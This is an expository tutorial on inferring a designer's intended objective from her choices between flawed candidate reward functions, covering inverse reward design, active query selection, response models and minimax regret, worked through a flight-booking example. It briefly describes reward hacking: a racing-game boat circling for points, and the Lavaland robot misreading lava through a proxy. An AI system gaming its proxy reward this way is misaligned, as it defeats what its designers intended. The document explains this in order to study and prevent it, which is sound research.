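# Eliciting an intended objective from comparisons between candidate rules or reward functions

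## What does it mean to compare objectives?

Preference elicitation is the practice of inferring what someone wants from the choices she makes. Usually she chooses between outcomes, such as two flats, two treatments, or two answers from a chatbot. In a less familiar branch, she chooses between objectives, where an objective is any rule that scores outcomes and so ranks them. An engineer might compare two formulas for scoring a robot's behaviour, and a hospital might compare two ways of weighing missed diagnoses against false alarms. A committee might compare two voting rules, or two formulas for adding up its members' welfare. The person choosing, called the designer here, has an *intended objective*, which she can use to make judgments but cannot fully write down. She compares *candidate objectives*, most or all of them flawed, and her answers serve as evidence about the intended one.

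Much of the formal work comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns to act so as to collect as high a numerical score as possible. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, use an example that needs no robot. Alice wants software to buy her plane tickets. She likes cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid a red-eye, meaning a flight with an overnight leg. Price, number of stops and the presence of an overnight leg are *features*, measurable properties of an outcome. A *reward function* turns features into a single number, in the simplest case by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. Alice's intended reward function is therefore

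value = −(price in dollars) − 5 × (number of stops) − 3 × (1 if overnight, otherwise 0).

A *policy* is the agent's way of choosing actions in each situation. For the ticket buyer, it determines which flight to take from any list. A *trajectory* is the sequence of situations and actions that follows when the policy runs. A robot's trajectory may be a long path through a building, while the ticket buyer's is one purchase. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) formally sets out these terms and the rest of the basic vocabulary.

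Alice cannot state her formula. She starts by penalising only price, and the agent buys a $6 flight with a stopover. She sees that a $7 nonstop flight would have been better, so she adds a penalty of 5 per stop. The agent then buys the $7 flight, and she thinks she is done. But she has forgotten about red-eyes, and from the next list of flights the agent buys a cheap overnight one that she would have turned down. The function she gave it was a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the intended one. A proxy can also be learned. One example in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) is a neural network fitted to people's choices, as is usual when training chatbots on human feedback.

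Even the features are often stand-ins for the designer's aims. In a route-planning example from *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) start with aims such as "minimize passenger discomfort", which no sensor measures, and replace each with something a program can record, such as a satisfaction score or the car's peak acceleration. They add that experts, too, still commonly design reward functions by trial and error.

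Alice may recognise the better of two objectives even when she cannot state the right one, because comparing is easier than specifying. To write a reward function, she has to anticipate every situation the agent may meet and assign a weight to every feature that could matter there. Comparing two purchases requires much less. Alice never thought about night flights because no purchase had drawn her attention to them, but she has an opinion as soon as she sees an overnight flight beside a daytime one. Mindermann and colleagues base their method on the premise that people evaluate behaviour much better than they design rewards. In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture on training language models, Lambert similarly claims that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it.

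Both sources treat this as a working premise and neither measures it. Mindermann and colleagues simulated all of their designers (a later section covers how well real people do). Lambert also warns that a single score reduces many qualities to one number, and that preferences shift with context and framing. It is therefore a simplification to assume that the intended objective stays fixed while the designer answers questions about it.

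### Text, behaviour and verdicts

A designer who says that one objective is better than another may be relying on different kinds of evidence. She may have read the text of the two rules, or their weights. She may have watched the *induced behaviour*, which is what an agent does when it optimises a given candidate in a given environment. Or she may have checked verdicts on cases by taking two outcomes, seeing which one the candidate scores higher, and deciding whether she agrees. Checking a verdict this way requires only a little arithmetic, without running an agent.

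The results can disagree even in an example as small as Alice's. Here is one list of flights that fits its prices, with each flight's value under her intended objective.

| Flight | Stops | Overnight | Intended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 1 | yes | −14 |
| $7 | 0 | yes | −10 |
| $8 | 1 | no | −13 |

Now give her three candidate reward functions.

| Candidate | Weight per dollar | Weight per stop | Weight if overnight | Flight the agent buys | Verdict on $6 against $8 |
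|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −3 | −5 | $8 | $8 |
| B | −1 | −5 | 0 | $7 | $6 |
| C | −10 | −40 | −25 | $7 | $8 |

Judging by their text, she might well rank the objectives A, B, C. A covers everything she cares about at prices that seem sensible, B leaves out night flights, and C looks absurd if she reads its weights as dollars. Judged by behaviour, B and C tie for first because both lead to buying the flight she wants, while A leads to buying one worth $3 less to her. On the choice between the $6 flight and the $8 flight alone, A and C match her preference and B does not.

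C looks absurd only because of its units. If we divide its weights by ten, a stop costs $4 and a red-eye $2.50, which is close to what she thinks. Shi and Knox note that only the direction of the weight vector matters, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change any comparison between outcomes. This alone makes reading raw weights a poor way to judge a rule.

Comparing objectives by behaviour also has a weakness, because behaviour depends on the environment. If a nonstop daytime flight at $8 is added to the list, B and C no longer tie. A and C both select the new flight, which is now the best for Alice, while B still selects the $7 red-eye. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot whose designer tested it only on grass and dirt. Her reward function produced good behaviour there but included nothing to keep the robot out of lava.

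Checking how a reward function ranks specific cases can expose faults that a reader of its formula would miss. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) tested whether published reward functions for self-driving cars correctly ranked a pair of trajectories, one of which was a crash. Seven of the nine ranked the crash higher. Researchers had written and published all nine, so reading the formulas had evidently not been enough to catch the fault. Passing this check does not rule out other faults, because a reward function that ranks one pair correctly may still misrank another.

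Research on reward functions mostly judges them by the behaviour they induce. *ROOT* (2026), a method that searches for reward programs to match a user's wishes, treats the policy as the output of a training procedure that takes an environment and a reward function. It defines a candidate's error as the gap between the resulting behaviour and what the user had in mind. Only the user has the standard for measuring that gap, so the search cannot compute it and uses a model that interprets video in place of the user.

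*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a general way to separate the option a person chooses from the behaviour that gives it value. Its *grounding function* maps each option to the trajectories it stands for. A trajectory maps to itself, while a proxy reward maps to the trajectories the robot would follow in the training environment if it optimised that proxy. This account does not describe a designer who judges proxy rewards by reading their weights, and a method that relies on it will misinterpret her answers.

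### How likely is each answer?

A *query* is one question to the designer: a small set of candidates from which she picks the best. To learn from her answer, a method needs a *response model*, the assumed probability of each answer given the intended objective. The standard one is exponential:

P(choose i) = exp(β × vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β × vⱼ)

Here vᵢ is the value, under the intended objective, of the behaviour that candidate i induces, and the sum runs over all candidates in the query. The *rationality parameter* β measures how reliably the designer picks the better option. When β is zero she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit her chance of error falls to zero.

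Mindermann and colleagues give Alice a query with two reward functions, both of which ignore stopovers. One leads the agent to buy the $6 flight and the other the $8 flight. By her intended objective these are worth −14 and −13, a gap of 1. With two options the formula reduces to

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)),

so Alice picks the better reward function with probability 0.62 if β is 0.5, 0.73 if β is 1, and 0.95 if β is 3. Tripling the gap does the same as tripling β. Between candidates that buy the $7 and the $8 flight, where the gap is 3, she would choose correctly 95% of the time even at β = 1. The model thus concentrates errors in close calls, where they cost least.

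So β also means nothing without a unit of value. If Alice counted in cents, the same behaviour would correspond to a β one hundred times smaller. Mindermann and colleagues set β to 0.5 in their simulations, which describes a more careful designer than it may seem to, because the simulated flights vary widely in value. Each flight had 20 features, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, with weights anywhere from −9 to 9. Two flights commonly differ by 10 points, and at β = 0.5 the simulated designer judges such a pair correctly more than 99% of the time.

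Larger queries work the same way. If a third candidate that buys the $7 flight is added, the probabilities at β = 1 become 0.94 for the $7 flight, 0.05 for the $8 flight and 0.02 for the $6 flight, to two decimals. The odds between the $8 and the $6 flight stay at about 2.7 to 1. This requires the substantive assumption that a new option never changes how people weigh the old ones against each other.

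The idea behind such models dates to 1927, when the psychologist Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He started from the fact that the same person may prefer one handwriting sample today and the other tomorrow. He supposed that the excellence a judge perceives in a sample fluctuates around a typical value, and he defined his scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal curve. How often one sample beats the other then gives the distance between them. If one wins 73% of the time and both fluctuate equally, they lie about 0.87 standard deviations apart. Thurstone meant the method for opinions on disputed public issues as well as for physical weights.

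The exponential form has a separate history, which *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces. Zermelo published it in 1928 for rating chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Their model gives each item a positive strength, and the chance that item i beats item j is i's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Setting each strength to exp(β × value) gives the formula above. Luce's 1959 work covers choices from larger sets. In practice, Thurstone's normal curve and the Bradley–Terry formula usually give very similar fits, so the choice between them matters little. Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry model the backbone of reward modelling for today's language models.

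The choice of β matters more. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form as the description that assumes the least about someone who settles for a nearly best option, with a lower β for someone who accepts worse options. This justification does not determine which β to use for a particular person. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating β is especially harmful, since the method is then treating mistakes as firm evidence.

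### Why compare reward functions at all?

Alice could compare trajectories instead of reward functions. In a *trajectory query*, she sees two purchases, or two recordings of a robot, and says which she prefers. The same response model applies, with the value of each trajectory in place of vᵢ. The question of what it means to compare objectives arises directly for Mindermann and colleagues, because they designed their queries so that Alice could answer every one by looking at trajectories.

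Their main reason for using reward queries is that someone has to search for an informative question, and the space of reward functions is typically much smaller and more structured than the space of trajectories. In one of their test environments, an agent makes 20 moves on a 10-by-10 grid, each in any of four directions. That allows up to 4²⁰ sequences of moves, about a trillion, whereas a linear reward function for the same grid has 20 weights. They also argue that reward queries produce behaviour that is easier to judge. Each trajectory that Alice sees is optimal for some reward function, so it looks purposeful, whereas a random trajectory may not. If she understands the features, she can also adjust a few weights directly without studying trajectories.

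These arguments are still untested. Mindermann and colleagues ran no comparison against trajectory queries, and they list the greater efficiency of reward queries as a hypothesis. The point about size also weakens when a method can invent its trajectories. Shi and Knox find the difference in features that would cut the remaining range of weights roughly in half, then construct two hypothetical outcomes with that difference. Their method also searches over weights, but the designer compares only outcomes. They concede that people without expertise may struggle with hypotheticals far from anything they know, and in those cases Mindermann and colleagues' point about purposeful behaviour still applies. Shi and Knox's case is also theoretical, with no human subjects.

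Despite these advantages, comparing reward functions has a drawback that trajectory queries avoid. Before anyone can judge a reward function by its behaviour, an agent has to optimise it, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this means solving a planning problem for every proxy under consideration. The planning is trivial for a list of flights. In their experiments on choosing queries from fixed sets, Mindermann and colleagues limited the computation by drawing a pool of 100 reward functions and computing the behaviour of each in advance. A small pool can suffice because many reward functions share the same optimal policy, so removing most of the functions still leaves most of the possible behaviours.

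Comparing reward functions takes more work in a racing game. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes a system that trains a separate driving agent for each reward function being compared. A model that reads both images and text then judges every pair of agents from video and driving data, and a Bradley–Terry model converts these judgments into a ranking. Ten candidates require 45 comparisons and ten training runs, and a run that goes badly can make a good reward function look poor. To reduce training, the system starts with a larger batch of reward functions, scores each by how well it agrees with previously collected preferences, and trains agents only for those that agree best.

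## What does a choice between two flawed reward functions reveal?

Alice's second reward function penalised price and stopovers and put no weight on night flights. The missing weight is weak evidence about whether she minds flying overnight. She wrote the function with one list of flights in front of her, and it made the agent buy the flight she wanted from that list. The agent would have bought the same flight under any overnight penalty below $6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose this cautious reading, which they call *inverse reward design*, instead of the literal one, in which the missing weight means that she doesn't mind.

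On this reading, a proxy reward is an observation about the intended objective, and its meaning depends on the environment in which the designer tried it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret ordinary speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. A robot that receives a reward function can likewise consider the other functions its designer could have written and how it would have behaved under each.

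### From a written reward to a posterior

The designer in this model chooses among all the reward functions she could write, and she tends to choose one whose induced behaviour in the training environment is good by her intended objective. This is the exponential response model again, with a very large menu:

P(w̃ | w*) = exp(β × w*·φ̃) / Z(w*)

Here w* is the weights of the intended objective and w̃ is the weights of the proxy. The vector φ̃ holds the average features of the agent's behaviour when it optimises w̃ in the training environment, so w*·φ̃ is the value of that behaviour to the designer. Z(w*), the *normalising constant*, is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy on the menu, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The proxy's weights affect the probability only through the behaviour they induce, so the designer is equally likely to write either of two proxies that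 lead to the same behaviour.

Bayes' rule turns this around. It starts from a *prior*, the probability of each possible intended objective before the designer has written anything, and updates it:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Rescaling the probabilities so that they sum to one gives the *posterior*, the probability of each possible intended objective given what she wrote.

Suppose the agent already knows that Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stopover, and that her overnight penalty is equally likely to be $0 or $3. Let β be 1, and let the menu contain one reward function for each of the three flights on her list. (These are assumptions for illustration, here and wherever the example returns.) If the penalty is $0, the $6, $7 and $8 flights are worth −11, −7 and −13 to her, and the probability that she writes the function that buys the $7 flight is 0.98. If the penalty is $3, the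 values are −14, −10 and −13, and the probability is 0.94. When she writes that function, the agent's probability for the $3 penalty falls from 0.50 to 0.49, even though $3 is the true penalty. Her choice barely distinguishes the two hypotheses because the $7 flight is the best on the list under both.

### Why the normalising constant is costly

Z(w) differs between hypotheses, so it cannot be dropped as a common factor. Without it, the calculation would favour any objective that gives high scores to everything. In Alice's case, the exponential alone would favour the no-penalty hypothesis by 20 to 1, only because the $7 flight scores three points higher when overnight legs carry no penalty. Dividing by Z(w) corrects for this by comparing the behaviour she obtained with the behaviour that other proxies would have produced.

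The sum is hard to compute because it includes every reward function she could have written, which is an infinite set if weights can take any value, and each term requires solving a separate planning problem. Statisticians call such a likelihood *doubly intractable*, since both it and the posterior have a normalising constant that is hard to compute. Mindermann and colleagues point out that the posterior's constant needs no further planning, because it sums over possible intended objectives and reuses behaviour that the agent has already worked out.

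Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One replaces the full menu with a random sample of proxies, whose behaviour the agent computes once and then reuses. They found that it helped to add, for each hypothesis under test, a term for that hypothesis's optimal behaviour. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) says this is probably because the largest term dominates a sum of exponentials, and no behaviour scores higher on an objective than the one that optimises it. Adding the term requires solving one more planning problem per hypothesis.

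The other approximation borrows from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from demonstrations of good behaviour. In its maximum-entropy version, a demonstrator follows a trajectory ξ with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Normalising then means summing over trajectories, with no need to consider other proxies:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × [exp(w·φ̃) / Σ exp(w·φ(ξ))]^β

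The expression in brackets is the probability of one demonstration with features φ̃, and raising it to the power β gives the probability of β such demonstrations. The robot therefore plans with the proxy in the training environment, records the features of its own behaviour, and proceeds as if the designer had demonstrated that behaviour β times. The more confidence it has in her skill at writing rewards, the more demonstrations it assumes. The designer never has to give a demonstration herself, which Hadfield-Menell counts as an advantage. For example, a person can specify where a robot arm with seven joints should go, but no one can steer it there by operating its motors directly.

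The two calculations agree at β = 1 in Alice's three-flight example but differ at β = 20. There the exact formula leaves the $3 hypothesis at 0.50, because a designer that reliable would obtain the $7 flight under either hypothesis. The approximation lowers it to 0.29 because it treats her as having bought the $7 flight twenty times in a row, with some chance of a slip each time. A run without slips is more likely if no other flight comes close, so the approximation's result reflects evidence about the runner-up that a single written reward doesn't contain.

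### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on the robot whose designer forgot about lava. In their simulation, Lavaland, the robot moves in four directions on a grid. It should reach a target quickly, avoid grass where it can, and never enter lava. The training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava, and compared robots that used the posterior, computed by either approximation, with one that took the proxy literally.

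The experiment had four versions, which differ in what the robot can sense.

| Version | What the robot senses | Why the proxy fails on the test maps |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect | One indicator for each terrain, including lava | The weight on lava made no difference in training |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors, each with indicators for dirt, grass and target | Lava looks like a target to one sensor and like grass to the other |
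| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, with no indicator for lava | The proxy is a linear fit to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target |
| Classifier | The same 50 numbers, sorted into dirt, grass or target | The classifier puts lava into one of the three familiar classes |

*Reward hacking* means scoring highly on a proxy reward while doing badly by the intended objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a boat in a racing game that circled to collect points and never finished the race. In Lavaland, the two sensors always agree during training, so a proxy based on one produces the same behaviour as a proxy based on the other. When the sensors disagree about a cell in the test map, a robot that reasons about its training environment has no grounds for trusting either one.

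The robots that used the posterior entered lava less often than the literal robot in both of the simpler versions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found much the same pattern with raw observations, although neither the designer nor the robot had a concept of lava there. The classifier version was much harder for every method. The classifier labelled some lava cells as targets, and the inference had to recover its uncertainty from the classifier's labels alone, which hid what was unusual about the lava.

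The posterior alone does not make the robot avoid lava. Every weight on lava fits the training behaviour equally well, so the posterior leaves that weight as uncertain as it was before. A robot that maximised its average reward under the posterior would plan with the average weight, which might not penalise lava. In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell conceded that such a robot might still drive straight through it. As far as the robot can tell, the new terrain could just as well be a magic carpet that carries it to the gold.

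The robot avoids lava because it combines the posterior with cautious planning. It samples possible objectives from the posterior and chooses the path with the highest worst-case reward across them. The literal robot used neither the posterior nor cautious planning, so comparing the two robots doesn't show how much each contributed. The posterior does determine where the caution applies, since the reward for lava varies across the possible objectives while the reward for dirt is mostly the same.

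Worst-case planning also requires its designers to choose a reference point on which all the sampled reward functions agree, because the inference cannot supply one. Adding a constant to a reward function changes no choice between paths, but it can change which of the sampled functions counts as the worst. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that his first attempt failed completely for this reason. The reference point determines what the robot does when it is unsure. If the reference is the starting position, the robot tends to stay where it is. If it is the average behaviour from training, the robot tries to reproduce that behaviour. The training reference worked best in a preliminary comparison, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute to the similarity between training and test maps. With either reference, a robot that avoids unfamiliar things will also avoid valuable ones, such as a pot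 of gold it has not seen before.

The Lavaland experiment provides better evidence about the planning method than about designers, because no designer wrote any of the rewards. The experimenters drew the proxy reward at random in the two simpler versions, and in the other two they set it to +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The experiment therefore does not show whether people write reward functions in the way the likelihood describes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats errors as independent accidents and leaves out systematic bias. They also rely on linear rewards and on a prior that gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the intended objective.

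### More environments or more questions

The inference also requires knowing the environment the designer had in mind. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that this could mean either the environment in which the designer tested the agent, which is on record, or the one the designer imagined while writing the reward function, which the robot would have to guess. He added that designers choose test environments partly to communicate what matters to them, and the model ignores that information.

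*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* instead assumes that, given the intended objective, the proxy is independent of the environment in which the agent acts. This assumption fits a designer who chooses a proxy without considering where the agent will act. But if a designer adjusts the proxy until the behaviour looks right in one environment, the proxy depends on that environment, and its remaining faults are likely to be ones that the environment could not expose. Inverse reward design relies on this dependence.

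We can learn more by having the designer write several proxies. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), she writes a separate reward function for each training environment that only has to work there. The method treats the proxies as independent given the intended objective, so it multiplies their likelihoods to get a single posterior. It then maximises expected reward, without the worst-case planning used in Lavaland. Alice would write one reward function for today's list and another for a list on which night flights made a difference.

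Mindermann and colleagues instead stay in one environment and ask more questions about it. In *active* inverse reward design, the designer answers a series of small queries, and the method updates the posterior after each answer. The response model is the same, but Z(w) now sums over only the candidates in the query. When the query is a pair, Z(w) can be computed exactly from the two behaviours the candidates induce.

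Small menus can reveal more about a designer's objective than large ones, which is easiest to see with a designer who never errs. If she sees all n candidates at once, she picks the best, and she picks it again whenever she sees the same menu, so there are at most n different results. If she compares the candidates in pairs instead, enough comparisons reveal a complete ordering, of which there are up to n! (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). Three candidates have six possible orderings but only three possible winners, and 100 candidates have up to about 10¹⁵⁸ orderings but only 100 possible winners. The real number of orderings is smaller, since candidates that induce the same behaviour tie and some orderings fit no objective under consideration.

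The ranking of the bad candidates matters because the best behaviour in training may not be available later. If next week's list has no nonstop flight, an agent that has learned only that Alice prefers the $7 nonstop has to guess how she would choose among the rest.

A large menu still works better at first. One choice from 100 equally likely candidates can cut the possibilities to a hundredth, while a choice between two can at best halve them. Small menus do better once the best behaviour is mostly known. In simulations by Mindermann and colleagues, they overtook the full menu after as few as five questions.

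A designer who sometimes errs reveals a little about the other candidates even when she sees every option. Under the earlier assumptions about Alice, if she mistakenly chose the function that buys the $8 flight, the odds in favour of the $3 penalty would rise by a factor of 19. But even if the $3 penalty is right, she would make that mistake less than 5% of the time. Leaving the $7 flight out of the query makes her compare the remaining options directly.

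### What Alice's answer reveals

Alice's earlier query left out the $7 flight in this way, since one reward function led to the $6 overnight flight and the other to the $8 daytime flight. Both reward functions ignored stopovers. For example, both might have a weight of −1 per dollar, with the first putting no weight on night flights and the second a weight of −5. Both flights have one stop, so Alice's stopover penalty cancels out, whatever its size. Her choice then depends on whether avoiding a night flight is worth $2 to her.

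She picks the function that buys the $8 flight. With β = 1 and even odds between the two hypotheses, Bayes' rule gives the following.

| Overnight penalty | Value of $6 flight | Value of $8 flight | Probability of her answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | −11 | −13 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| $3 | −14 | −13 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

The last figure is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12). The flights and the answer come from Mindermann and colleagues, but the hypotheses, the even odds and the resulting probabilities are illustrative. The answer to one question about two poor reward functions raised the probability of the $3 hypothesis to 0.86, after Alice's best reward function had left it at 0.49.

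The update can change what the agent buys. Before the answer, the average overnight penalty across the two hypotheses was $1.50, so an agent planning with that average would not have paid $2 more for a daytime flight. The average is now $2.58, so the agent would pay it. A larger β makes the update stronger. The probability of the $3 hypothesis would reach only 0.70 with β at 0.5 and would pass 0.99 with β at 3. If Alice had mistakenly picked the other function, that probability would have fallen to 0.23 at β = 1.

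If her errors are independent, asking her again and getting the same answer would raise the probability from 0.86 to 0.97. But independence is doubtful here, because whatever misled her the first time may well mislead her again.

Alice's answer ranks two behaviours but does not mean she endorses either candidate reward function. The function she picked puts no weight on stopovers, so an agent that adopted it would book her a connecting flight to save a dollar. Her choice isn't evidence that she accepts this, because the two purchases had the same number of stops. It also doesn't support the candidate's overnight weight of −5, since a weight of −3 or −50 would have led to the same purchase and the same answer. The method therefore keeps neither reward function and uses her answer only to revise its posterior over what she wants.

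Flawed candidates can therefore be useful as long as they induce behaviours whose ranking is informative, even if they don't resemble the intended objective or can't express it. Alice might dislike an overnight stopover more than the sum of her two separate penalties. A linear reward function, which adds up weighted features, can't represent this, but her choices among linear functions could still reveal it. Mindermann and colleagues recovered simulated objectives with such feature interactions from queries that used only linear candidates.

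The answer does not show why one behaviour is better. The $6 and $8 flights differ in both price and timing, so Alice's choice shows how she trades one against the other but gives no separate value for either. The reason for a preference is harder to identify when the behaviour is longer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses preferences between whole trajectories to correct a faulty proxy, and acknowledges that this makes it harder to tell which part of a trajectory led to the preference. Comparing shorter segments would make that easier, but it would require knowing how people judge a segment. The paper cites a 2022 finding that people's preferences between segments depend less on the rewards collected in each than on how far each falls short of the best available behaviour. Both measures predict the same preferences between whole trajectories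 that start and end in the same state, in an environment without chance.

If an answer concerns only behaviour, the designer doesn't need to see the reward functions. *CRED* (2026) describes a method that draws possible reward weights from its current posterior, computes a trajectory for each, and asks a person to compare the trajectories in pairs. The method assumes the same exponential response model and linear rewards, but uses the candidate reward functions only to generate behaviours worth asking about.

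## Which reward functions should the designer be asked to compare?

Alice's answer about the $6 and $8 flights taught the agent more than her answers about most other pairs of reward functions would have. Many pairs lead to the same purchase, and for others the agent can already predict which purchase Alice would prefer. An *active* method therefore scores possible queries in advance and asks the one with the highest score.

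The usual score is *expected information gain*, which is how much an answer should reduce the uncertainty about the intended objective, averaged over the answers the designer might give. It relies on *entropy*, a measure of unpredictability. The entropy of an answer is −Σ p × log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible answer. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. Mindermann and colleagues calculate the gain as

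gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer if the intended objective were known),

where H is the entropy and the average runs over the posterior. The first term is large when the agent can't predict the answer. Part of that unpredictability comes from the designer's own errors and would remain even if the agent knew exactly what she wanted. The second term subtracts it.

This example uses the two hypotheses from before (an overnight penalty of $0 or $3, equally likely, with β = 1) and adds a $13 nonstop daytime flight to Alice's list. Each row below is a query with two reward functions, identified by the flights they lead the agent to buy.

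| Flights compared | P(dearer flight) if penalty is $0 | P(dearer flight) if penalty is $3 | Entropy of answer (bits) | Entropy if objective known (bits) | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 and $8 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| $8 and $13 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| $6 and $7 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |

Alice is equally likely to choose the $8 or the $13 flight, because both are daytime flights and the extra $5 is exactly what she would pay to avoid the stopover on the cheaper one. Her answer is as unpredictable as possible, so an agent that looked only at the first term would ask this question before the other two. But she would be guessing under either hypothesis, so the agent would learn nothing about night flights from her answer. Asking about the $6 and $7 flights is also unhelpful, because the agent already knows which she will choose. A good question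 is one that Alice can answer confidently but the agent cannot predict. If she were more reliable, with β at 3, the gain from the first query would rise from 0.30 to 0.85 bits.

### Building the query

Scoring one query takes little compute once the agent has worked out each candidate's behaviour, but there are too many queries to score them all. A pool of 100 candidates contains about 75 million sets of five. Mindermann and colleagues build the set greedily instead. They start with a random candidate, try adding each of the others, keep the one that gives the highest gain, and repeat until the query is full. This takes at most about 500 evaluations.

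In a *feature query*, the designer sets one or more weights herself and the method fixes the rest. Suppose Alice sets the overnight weight for her original list of three flights, with the price weight fixed at −1. If the method fixes the stopover weight at −5, the agent buys the $7 flight for any overnight penalty below $6. She wants that flight whether or not she minds flying at night, so her setting gives little information. If the method fixes the stopover weight at zero, the agent buys the $6 flight for overnight penalties below $2 and the $8 flight for those above $2, so her setting shows whether a daytime flight is worth $2 more to her. The second query is more useful, even though its stopover weight is further from her true weight.

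Mindermann and colleagues choose the free weights greedily and tune the fixed ones with a random search followed by gradient descent, which took a few seconds per query on one graphics processor. Doing both worked best, although choosing only the free weights and leaving the others at zero also gave good results. They suggest that people may find it easier to set a few sliders than to compare two reward functions that differ on many features, some favouring one function and some the other. A single query can also cover many functions, such as 27 with three free weights at three levels each.

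They tested these methods on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent picks one of 100 flights. In the other, it moves around a grid with walls and 20 objects, and should approach the "hot" objects and avoid the "cold" ones. A simulated designer answered 20 queries about one training environment. After each answer, the agent planned in 100 new environments, using the average reward function under its posterior. The researchers measured its *regret*, which is how far its behaviour fell short of the best available behaviour, as measured by the intended objective.

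The small queries that overtook the full menu were chosen at random. Selecting queries actively lowered regret further. Greedily chosen queries of five candidates did much better than random ones and matched the best of 10,000 random queries. Their advantage over random queries grew with time, probably because a random query is unlikely to address the little uncertainty that remains at the end. Larger queries also reduced the total regret over the 20 questions, but this result assumes that people answer larger queries just as well as smaller ones, which Mindermann and colleagues call unrealistic.

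The simulation also favoured these methods by generating the designer's answers from the same response model that the inference assumed, with the same β, and by always including the intended objective among the possibilities that the agent considered (a million in most experiments). The results therefore show that the selection works when the model of the designer is right.

### Questions that limit the worst loss

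Information gain counts all uncertainty about the intended objective, including uncertainty that could never change what the agent does. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that many different reward weights lead to the same behaviour, so a method that tries to determine every weight can waste questions.

An older approach works directly with losses. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, start with a set of feasible reward functions, meaning those that the answers so far have not ruled out, and assign no probabilities to them. For each policy, they find the feasible reward function under which it would lose the most compared with the best policy. That loss is the policy's *maximum regret*, and they recommend the policy for which it is smallest:

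minimax regret = min over policies π of max over feasible r of [best value under r − value of π under r].

If this number is $3, the recommended policy is guaranteed to be at most $3 worse than the best one under any feasible objective. Questioning can stop when the designer finds this guarantee good enough.

This example shows how the two approaches differ. Suppose Alice must choose among three flights, each with one stop. The $6 flight is overnight and the $8 flight is during the day. A new $5 daytime flight requires crossing a city to change airports. The agent thinks Alice is equally likely to be willing to pay $0 or $3 to avoid flying overnight. It also thinks there is a 98% chance that she doesn't mind changing airports and a 2% chance that she would pay $40 to avoid it. The table shows how much she would lose by buying each flight.

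| Overnight penalty | Airport penalty | Loss from $5 flight | Loss from $6 flight | Loss from $8 flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $1 | $3 |
| $3 | $0 | $0 | $4 | $3 |
| $0 | $40 | $39 | $0 | $2 |
| $3 | $40 | $37 | $1 | $0 |

Suppose Alice makes no mistakes and the agent can ask her only one question. Asking her to compare two reward functions that lead to the $6 and $8 flights would determine the overnight penalty, and comparing two that lead to the $5 and $8 flights would determine the airport penalty. The information gain is 1 bit for the overnight question but only 0.14 bits for the airport question, because the agent is already nearly sure of the airport answer. An agent that maximizes information gain would therefore ask the overnight question.

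Minimax regret selects the airport question. Before she answers a question, the safest purchase is the $8 flight, with a worst-case loss of $3. Asking about night flights might leave the worst-case loss at $3. Asking about airports reduces it to at most $1, and to zero if she doesn't mind changing airports, because the $5 flight is then best whatever she thinks of night flights. The agent could stop there without learning her penalty for night flights.

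The airport question is also better by the agent's own probabilities, because it would save Alice an average of 75 cents on this purchase. The overnight question would save her nothing, since the agent would buy the $5 flight after either answer. But the overnight answer might matter for another list, so information gain is easier to defend when nobody knows which decisions the agent will face later.

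Because minimax regret ignores probabilities, it would select the same question even if the chance of a $40 penalty were one in a million. An extreme reward function can therefore dominate the choice of questions however unlikely it is, and someone still has to decide which reward functions are feasible. Ellis and colleagues describe a compromise that keeps the posterior and weights losses by it. It looks for two probable reward functions where the best behaviour under each scores badly under the other, then asks the designer to choose between those two behaviours. In Alice's case it would compare the $5 and $6 flights, which also settles the airport penalty. Ellis and colleagues generalise the idea by letting the designer of the system specify when two reward functions count as equivalent, for example when they rank behaviours in the same order. They report improvements of up to 85% over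 information gain in learning rewards that carry over to new settings.

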